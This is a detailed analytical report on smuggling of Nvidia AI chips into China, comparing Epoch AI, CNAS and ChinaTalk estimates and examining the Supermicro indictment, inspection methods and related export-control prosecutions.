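Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's banned AI chips from dozens of sellers, many of whom advertise openly, whereas Huawei allegedly obtained its processor dies through one customer of one factory. Selling the chips within China is legal if the seller pays the taxes. Reporters have therefore been able to find sellers and ask their prices, but nobody records total sales.

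*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the total. Its median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

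### Sellers, orders and prices

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and the newer H100. For another year, Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast but exchange data with other chips more slowly, so buyers had little need for smugglers. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that the number of restricted chips reaching China that year was in the hundreds. Early press reports mostly concerned tens of A100s at a time, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security. Chinese firms may have bought some of those chips before the ban.

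The trade grew after the United States banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that, according to industry sources, large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. That summer, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One broker sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks together would have sold at least 16,000 chips.

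The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later and spoke to 11 sellers. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Sellers told reporters they bought through foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. According to Lawfare, some people in mainland China also discussed the trade on the record with Steve Burke of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus.

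CNAS's researchers searched three Chinese websites for themselves. They found 57 listings for servers, which typically hold eight chips, and 75 for single cards. On one forum, some sellers stated how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying those averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400,

which is probably how CNAS arrived at an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The figure is shaky. Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have offered the same servers. On the other hand, someone buying thousands of chips would probably negotiate directly with a supplier, so the listings could miss the largest sales.

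Smugglers' markups varied widely. In one deal that Epoch AI records, servers worth about $50 million at the maker's price sold for more than $103 million. In another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million on three reported deals, more than twice what BIS spent enforcing all its export controls in 2024.

### The H20 restriction of 2025

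In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. China had bought almost $18 billion worth. The Financial Times reported in July that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of banned chips into China in the three months after the restriction. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025).

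Buyers most wanted the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* cites a price of 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a rack of eight, about 50 per cent more than in the United States. Sellers advertised on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and some offered the next model, the B300, before its release. One company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of hardware. If those sales were all B200 racks at these prices, they came to about 800 to 950 racks, or 6,500 to 7,600 chips.

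The market quietened in July, when Nvidia said that Washington would start granting H20 licences. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again. The United States has since allowed a larger legal supply. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. Legal H200s should take customers away from smugglers of H100s, but they are a poor substitute for B200s.

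In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Some go to buyers who never appear in an online market. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, according to contracts reviewed in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The chips were often a few items in a large mixed order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia goods.

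### Counting the alleged diversions

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One counts chips allegedly diverted from legal trade outside China, and the other counts sales inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Both use H100-equivalents because a count of chips treats an old A100 and a new B200 as the same thing. The conversion compares how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.5. The $1 billion of sales in mid-2025, for instance, amounted to about 24,000 chips. If 55 per cent were B200s and the rest were similar to H100s, they equalled

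24,000 × (0.55 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 1) ≈ 44,000 H100-equivalents.

The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained AI model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 scores poorly on this measure but is arguably better than the H100 for that purpose.

The diversion count covers 12 cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025.

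| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total. In one, prosecutors have charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation. In a smaller case, Hao Global, Epoch AI cites a plea deal as grounds for believing that 1,776 H100s reached China, but these make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

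### Correcting for undetected trade

The 282,000 could be too high, because allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every scheme that nobody has exposed. A simple correction for both problems is

*T* = *C* × *a* / *d*,

where *C* is the alleged total, *a* the share of it that is accurate and *d* the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's middle values are 80 per cent for accuracy and 25 per cent for detection, which give

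282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000.

In other words, about 226,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents are real, and three times as many went undetected.

The diversion method's published median is much lower, at about 530,000. Before applying the general correction, Epoch AI discounts individual cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, because an indictment is fairly strong evidence. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is press reporting on missing chips, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China.

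The midpoint of each range gives a rough idea of the effect. Three-quarters of the Supermicro total is about 106,000, and half of the Megaspeed total is about 56,000. Adding the other 30,000 gives about 191,000, which the same correction raises to roughly 610,000. To reach 530,000, the discounted cases would have to total about 166,000. The remaining gap is not surprising, because the smaller cases also have discounts and the middle of the Megaspeed range may be below 25,000 chips.

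The result depends far more on the detection rate than on these discounts.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total without case discounts | Total with midpoint discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The 90 per cent range for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, and varying the detection rate alone produces most of that spread.

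A low detection rate also magnifies any mistake about a known case. At 80 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent detection, each alleged H100-equivalent adds 3.2 to the total. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the undiscounted estimate would fall by about 355,000, more than three times the number found.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent. Using the note's range barely changes the middle of the estimate, but it raises the low end of the undiscounted calculation from about 280,000 to 380,000.

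The note's numbers are more consistent with each other. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, the median is the square root of the product of the two bounds. For 10 and 60 per cent that is √(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245, which matches the median in the note. For 10 and 80 per cent it would be 0.283. The model therefore probably used 60 per cent, although the published description doesn't specify the distribution.

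Epoch AI's detection rate draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud, rather than on data about chip smuggling. Epoch AI has a reasonable argument for using these figures instead of those for other illicit goods, such as drugs. Stopping a shipment is hard, but catching a repeat offender later can expose every shipment recorded in the company's books, as an audit can expose years of unpaid tax.

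Even so, there are reasons to think the real rate is lower. A tax office can demand records from the people it audits, whereas CNAS reports that Chinese law and a US–China agreement restrict BIS investigations inside China. Large cases can also take years to reach court, and chips smuggled in late 2025 had been in China for only a few months when the estimate appeared in April 2026. A single rate for 2024 and 2025 therefore probably overstates how much of the recent trade has surfaced.

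Other features of the trade suggest a higher detection rate. The chips all come from Nvidia, and a scheme involving tens of thousands of them needs warehouses, brokers and large payments, any of which can attract attention. If investigators are better at finding large schemes than small ones, they could miss most smugglers and still know about most of the chips. A rate based on the number of tax or fraud cases would then be too low for estimating volume.

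Investigators could estimate the detection rate directly by comparing two independent searches. Suppose officials trace 1,000 smuggled chips through shipping records, and reporters separately note the serial numbers of 400 smuggled chips in China. If 100 of the 400 are on the officials' list, the officials have probably found about a quarter of the trade, and the total is around 4,000. The searches must be independent because a reporter who follows up an indictment will mostly find chips that officials already know about, which makes the estimated detection rate too high.

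Nobody has published the lists needed for this comparison. Epoch AI cannot even determine how many of the chips in the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times came from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

### Counting sellers instead

Epoch AI estimates resale volume by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give around 118,000 chips. Some companies import chips for themselves, so Epoch AI assumes that visible sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000.

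Both ranges come from CNAS, whose reasoning on volume is open to question. The news reports it collected suggested that the average seller handled about 200 chips a year, but CNAS used roughly that number as the bottom of its range. It based the top on sellers who reported orders in the hundreds each month. If 200 were the average, 70 sellers would have moved only 14,000 chips in 2024, a tenth of CNAS's estimate.

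But an average of 200 is hard to believe, since three reported deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips would account for about two-thirds of the 14,000. CNAS was probably right to use a higher figure, but the evidence doesn't show how much higher it should be.

The inputs for 2025 are weaker still, because reporters published fewer counts of sellers that year. Epoch AI widened its range to 20–200 sellers and allowed for much larger sellers during the H20 restriction, to account for a business the size of Gate of the Era. For the two years combined, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

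### How 530,000 and 700,000 became 660,000

Epoch AI combined the two methods with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input thousands of times. It averaged each result from the diversion method with one from the resale method, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is nevertheless closer to the resale figure.

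As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the two methods is equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million, so each has a median of 600,000. The nine possible pairs of results are equally likely, and their averages, in thousands, are 300, 450, 450, 600, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050 and 1,500. The median of these averages is 900,000, because a high result raises the average by more than a low one reduces it.

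Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, a total of 300,000 comes up once in nine tries instead of once in three. In the real estimate, the lower bound rose to 290,000, higher than either method's own.

That extra confidence is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. But five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the list of resale evidence, and both methods depend partly on what journalists found. If the press exaggerated the trade, both estimates would probably be too high. A more cautious estimate would put the central figure between 530,000 and 700,000 and keep a range about as wide as those of the separate methods.

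### CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI

Other estimates are lower, but the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of around 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The table uses the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, which gives a slightly lower figure for CNAS.

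| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but that their total computing power tripled because so many were B200s. Its estimate for 2025 is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's when measured in chips and 54 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, because it assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells.

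ChinaTalk confused chips with H100-equivalents when it calculated a total for both years. It added CNAS's 140,000 chips to its own 312,000 H100-equivalents and got 452,000. But CNAS had assumed that about a third of its chips were less powerful A100s, so ChinaTalk should have counted the 140,000 chips as closer to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's range for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, is also too wide for a 90 per cent range. Its low end matches the sum of the low ends for 2024 and 2025, and its high end matches the sum of the high ends. Both years are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

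The similarity of the estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and its 2025 simulation follows CNAS's approach. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS, and thanks the CNAS and ChinaTalk authors for their comments. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the mistake affects all three estimates.

The diversion count is the most independent part because it starts from named cases, but even there the estimates share evidence. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public.

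CNAS's model also shows that such estimates can easily miss a smuggling route. For 2024, CNAS considered two routes, small purchases by shell companies and bulk orders by cloud companies acting as fronts, and gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using both. If the suspicions are correct, the two largest cases in the later diversion count both involve bulk orders by a single company.

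ChinaTalk also checked its figures by estimating China's computing power from what the country's AI companies would need. A colleague's calculation came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of all chips that Chinese firms own or rent. But that count has a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and smuggled chips make up only about 16 per cent of it, so the two totals could still roughly match if the smuggling estimate were wrong by a factor of two.

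None of the estimates measures how many smuggled chips are in productive use. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether other engineers can keep large clusters running.

### What arrived after the market was public

This market was detected quickly. If large-scale smuggling began around the start of 2024, the first detailed newspaper investigations came about six or seven months later. Sellers posted photographs of their stock, so learning that the market existed did not require undercover work.

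The trade continued after The Wall Street Journal described the market. Epoch AI assigns 41 per cent of its 2024 total, or about 65,000 H100-equivalents, to the first half of that year. By its median figures, around 90 per cent of the smuggled computing power reached China after the Journal's report. That split is rough because it is based on H100 production rather than recorded sales, but the growth in B200 sales during 2025 makes the general pattern likely.

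To stop the next shipment, BIS needs the name of the company in Singapore or Malaysia that bought the server from its maker, but an advertisement in Shenzhen rarely includes it.

Early forecasts of chip smuggling gave officials little reason to act quickly. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that a determined effort could smuggle roughly 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 50 times higher, which puts it above that range. Either Grunewald and Aird badly underestimated smuggling, or the later models overestimate it.

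### Nvidia's denials and Huang's admission

Three American news organisations interviewed chip smugglers in 2024, and by the time of the Computex trade fair in 2025, Singapore had arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers in a case involving $390 million of transactions. These reports and arrests made it hard to defend the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the fair that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware reported.

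When the Financial Times published its findings that July, Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient. It may well be inefficient, but that doesn't show that buyers aren't doing it.

Public evidence of smuggling grew over the following months. A Senate Banking Committee document lists AI smuggling cases that the Justice Department announced in November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

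Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the hearing that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. He made his denial the same year, though he may have become suspicious only afterwards. In his opening statement, quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

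Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export laws. He blamed the long supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers who sell to data centres and cloud companies. The smuggled chips, he said, came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. If Megaspeed did not, the largest estimates of the trade are too high.

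The supply chain plausibly explains much of what Nvidia missed, but Nvidia sometimes looked further. According to a press account that Epoch AI quotes, the broker's order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was large enough that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to check that the equipment was properly installed.

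## The Supermicro servers and the inspections that missed them

The largest case in Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In 2024 and 2025, one customer in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of its servers, and US prosecutors allege that the customer was a cover for buyers in China. Supermicro's staff counted 2,107 servers during an inspection in August 2025, and a US Commerce Department officer carried out another inspection that December. According to the indictment, the customer's helpers had prepared non-working replicas for both.

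The indictment contains only accusations. Of the three men it names, one has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and one has never appeared in court. Supermicro and Nvidia are not defendants.

### The alleged route to China

Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises it and refers to the customer only as "Company-1". Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, allegedly told Company-1's executives to order the servers. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", allegedly helped arrange the orders and hide where the servers went.

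Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. The indictment says a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Only this last leg needed a licence. Anyone who saw only part of the route would have seen normal business. An American customs officer, for example, would have seen a company shipping goods to itself. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the payments went through banks in New York, where they would have looked like a customer paying its supplier.

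The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China in roughly three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that large quantities went at other times too, but give no figure for them. Spread evenly over two years, Company-1's purchases would average about $104 million a month, so the shipments in those three weeks equal nearly five months of average purchases.

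Supermicro should have been able to see the growth in Company-1's orders. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports that Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year, or about $7.7 million a week. The servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 were worth about $170 million a week. Few customers can have grown this fast, even though the weekly comparison exaggerates the change because servers arrive in large batches.

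The conspiracy began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The United States banned the A800 and H800 that month. Company-1's purchases began sometime in 2024, so the public learned of them 15 to 27 months after they started.

### Where the three defendants stand

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Obstruction was not among the three original charges. He must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. He is under home detention in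 New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which doesn't fit the October reports.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but it settles less about the others. If Sun hopes for a lighter sentence, he has a reason to help the prosecution, and Liaw's lawyers will be able to question him about that. The plea also doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

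Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). The lawyer argued that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence. EconoTimes lists Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027, so the trial may have been delayed again. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains at large.

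Supermicro has cut ties with all three men. In a letter to its stakeholders, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim of schemes that had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the schemes. The company's independent directors had been investigating since April, with help from an outside law firm and a consultancy. Their findings could well be right, but a company's own directors are not the most convincing people to clear it. A subpoena is not evidence for or against the company, because grand juries also demand records from witnesses and victims.

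Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating Supermicro too and had received only limited cooperation from the company, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities.

### Screening the buyer

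Supermicro was the first to check Company-1. A seller screens a customer by checking whether it is who it claims to be and whether the order makes sense for it. Most of the evidence is documents, such as company records, the end-user statement and proof that the buyer has somewhere to put the equipment.

As Company-1's purchases grew, the compliance team seems to have become concerned, and it put shipments on hold and started audits. The indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of getting the holds removed and undermining the audits. Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

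If the allegation about leases is true, somebody at Supermicro had probably asked where Company-1 was going to install so many machines. A lease is weak evidence of where servers will be installed, because it proves at most that somebody has rented a building. An electricity bill would have been a better test. If each server used 10 kilowatts, a round number chosen for illustration, 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts at full load. A customer could reply that it hadn't installed the machines yet, but this would become less believable every month, because AI servers lose value while they sit in boxes.

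The holds mean that Supermicro had detected a possible problem before either of the later inspections, even if it couldn't prove one. The remedy depends on how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. If they used their seniority to overrule the compliance team, the weakness was organisational, and Supermicro could fix it by letting only that team release a held shipment. If they gave the team false answers it couldn't check, that reform would have changed little. The published accounts of the indictment describe both false documents and interference with the audits, so both explanations may be partly true.

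Supermicro's claim that its compliance team was deceived is therefore believable. But the claim defends the company less well than it defends the team, because the company had given one of the alleged deceivers a seat on its board.

### The count of August 2025

In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team went to inspect the servers and recorded 2,107. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of replicas where Company-1 claimed to store them. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in South-East Asia.

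A count of the servers would expose a customer who had sold all of them, or one who had kept only half of an order, as long as the auditors knew how many to expect. It can't expose replicas that look right from the outside.

Replicas are also cheap compared with real servers. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion implies about 10,000 servers with eight chips each, at $250,000 a server. Suppose an empty case with convincing labels costs $1,000. Replicas of 2,107 servers would then cost about $2.1 million, while the real ones would be worth $527 million. A smuggler would pay far more than $2.1 million to get through an audit.

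The count may also have covered only part of the purchases, since 2,107 is about a fifth of 10,000. The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as Company-1 using several warehouses or buying some of the servers after August. But a count of the servers in a warehouse means little until somebody compares it with the number the seller has delivered and asks where the rest are.

Even a perfect audit in August would have come too late to stop the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China that spring. But it could have limited the damage by preventing further sales and warning the government earlier.

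### The Commerce Department's visit

The December visit was a post-shipment verification, a BIS end-use check on goods that have already left the United States. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse on 18 December, the day before the inspection. The two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers, then put the replicas back in Supermicro boxes. Some of these replicas had allegedly been displayed in August. Prosecutors say that during the visit Sun pretended to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

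Checking serial numbers is better than counting machines because each number ties a machine to a particular sale, so a customer can't pass off another server as the missing one. But if someone has moved the serial number sticker to a replica, the number will still match the seller's records, and the officer will be more confident than if he had only counted.

It isn't clear that the deception worked. The Justice Department says the defendants staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, but does not say which rating the officer gave. Supermicro claims in its letter that federal authorities were deceived, but it has an interest in saying so, because its failure looks more excusable if the government made the same mistake.

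The timing suggests that investigators already had doubts before the recording. Prosecutors filed the indictment 89 days later, on 17 March 2026, whereas BIS cases generally take four to five years. They probably could not have built a case of this size from nothing in three months. The officer may have expected to be lied to at the warehouse, in which case the visit produced useful evidence, so the August count is the clearer failure.

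An inspector has several ways to examine a server, and each one leaves something unchecked.

| Test | What it can establish | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lease and end-user statement | The buyer has made a promise and claims to have space | Forged papers, or a false promise |
| Count the boxes | The right number of objects is present | Replicas, or bricks if nobody opens the boxes |
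| Read the serial stickers | The labels match the sale | Replicas with the original labels |
| Open the case | The chips appear to be inside | Broken or older chips that look similar |
| Switch it on and run a task | The machine works | A real server borrowed from someone else |
| Compare the chips' electronic identifiers with the seller's records | These are the chips that the buyer bought | A sale the following week |

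The last two tests take time and require power, the right software and someone who knows how to use it. An officer trained to inspect machine tools and chemicals as well as servers may have none of these. Software that reports a chip's location could check machines between visits.

### How many machines to test

Nobody could switch on 2,107 servers in an afternoon, so an inspector has to choose a sample. If a share *f* of the machines are fake and the inspector picks *n* of them at random from a large warehouse, the chance of missing every fake is

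(1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 10 per cent of the servers are fake, each one picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being real, so testing 20 misses all the fakes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Testing 29 lowers this to about 5 per cent.

| Share of machines that are fake | Chance that 20 random tests miss every fake | Tests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
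| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |

Twenty-nine tests are about as informative for a warehouse of 2,000 servers as for one of 20,000, which helps an agency with few inspectors. At half an hour per machine, one person could finish them in about two working days.

The formula assumes that a test always recognises a fake. If a test recognises a fake only with probability *s*, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − *fs*)^*n*. With 10 per cent fakes and a test that works half the time, the chance that 20 tests miss every fake rises from 12 to 36 per cent. Counting boxes cannot reveal a fake, so *s* is zero and the chance of missing every fake is 100 per cent, whether the inspector counts 20 boxes or all 2,107.

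In the Supermicro case, using a test that a replica would fail probably mattered more than checking a large number of machines. If most of the machines on display were replicas, as prosecutors suggest, switching on two or three at random would almost certainly have exposed at least one.

Inspectors also have to choose the servers at random, and the host will try to influence the choice. If Company-1 had kept 100 real servers and put them beside the door, with 2,007 replicas behind them, an inspector who tested the 20 nearest machines would have found nothing wrong. A random sample of 20 from the whole floor would almost certainly have included a replica.

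Choosing machines from the seller's records is better still than choosing them from the warehouse floor, because a sample from the floor can't include a machine that has left the building. Suppose the seller had delivered 10,000 servers and the buyer claimed to have them all in one warehouse, but only 2,107 were there, all genuine. Sampling the floor would never reveal a problem. If the inspector instead picked two serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asked to see those machines, at least one would be missing about 96 per cent of the time.

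### Other prosecutions

Other server and chip prosecutions depended less on inspections at the buyer's premises. One came from Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation made public on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*), they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

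Hao Global fits the description of a shell company. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, then ran it from an empty office suite with a fake address. He bought from a supplier in North Carolina and acknowledged in writing that controlled products had to stay in the United States unless he had a licence. To the supplier this was a domestic sale, so it had no export to declare. More than $50 million for the purchases came by wire transfer from China. A basic check of the company's history and premises would have raised questions about it, even with Hsu's written acknowledgement.

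The first shipment left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, 91 days later. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, less than a third of what Hsu bought or tried to buy. If Epoch AI's count of 1,776 chips is right, that would be about $28,000 each, a believable price for an H100. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the court had scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

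The same operation led to charges against two other men over separate but related schemes. Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, allegedly paid workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

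Prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor had never completed a property deal and bought chips for China. In a Los Angeles case, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left, because neither destination required a licence at the time. Constantin reports that prosecutors in the Earthmade case charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

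In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China. Supermicro has said that its cooperation helped Taiwanese authorities seize 50 servers that someone had obtained by deception after a sale to an authorised reseller. That number is close to the 56 servers not alleged to have entered China, so they may be the same batch, but the published reports don't confirm this. ServerNews also reports that Taiwanese authorities detained four people who worked for Supermicro, two of whom later got bail.

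| Case | Goods at issue | Charges announced | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted in three weeks | March 2026 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
| Hao Global | $160 million exported or attempted | December 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Gong and Yuan | More than $30 million seized | December 2025 | Charged |
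| Earthmade | $300 million | About the start of October 2026 | Charged |
| Keelung | 130 servers, 74 allegedly in China | August 2026 | Nine people indicted |

Hao Global is the best documented of the smaller cases. The authorities intervened while shipments were still leaving the United States, where agents could stop a crate in Atlanta and send an undercover officer to a warehouse in New Jersey. Most of Company-1's alleged scheme, however, took place in Taiwan and South-East Asia, where American officials have to ask other governments for help.

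Even with good evidence, prosecutions take time and can fail. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. These have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but in one case a court excluded key evidence.

### How much BIS can check

BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. CNAS's comparison with smugglers' profits implies that the bureau spent less than $70 million enforcing all its export controls in 2024. Company-1 spent more than that at Supermicro in an average month. BIS had nine officers abroad in 2023, and they would have to find a warehouse full of replicas while also checking machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else on the control list.

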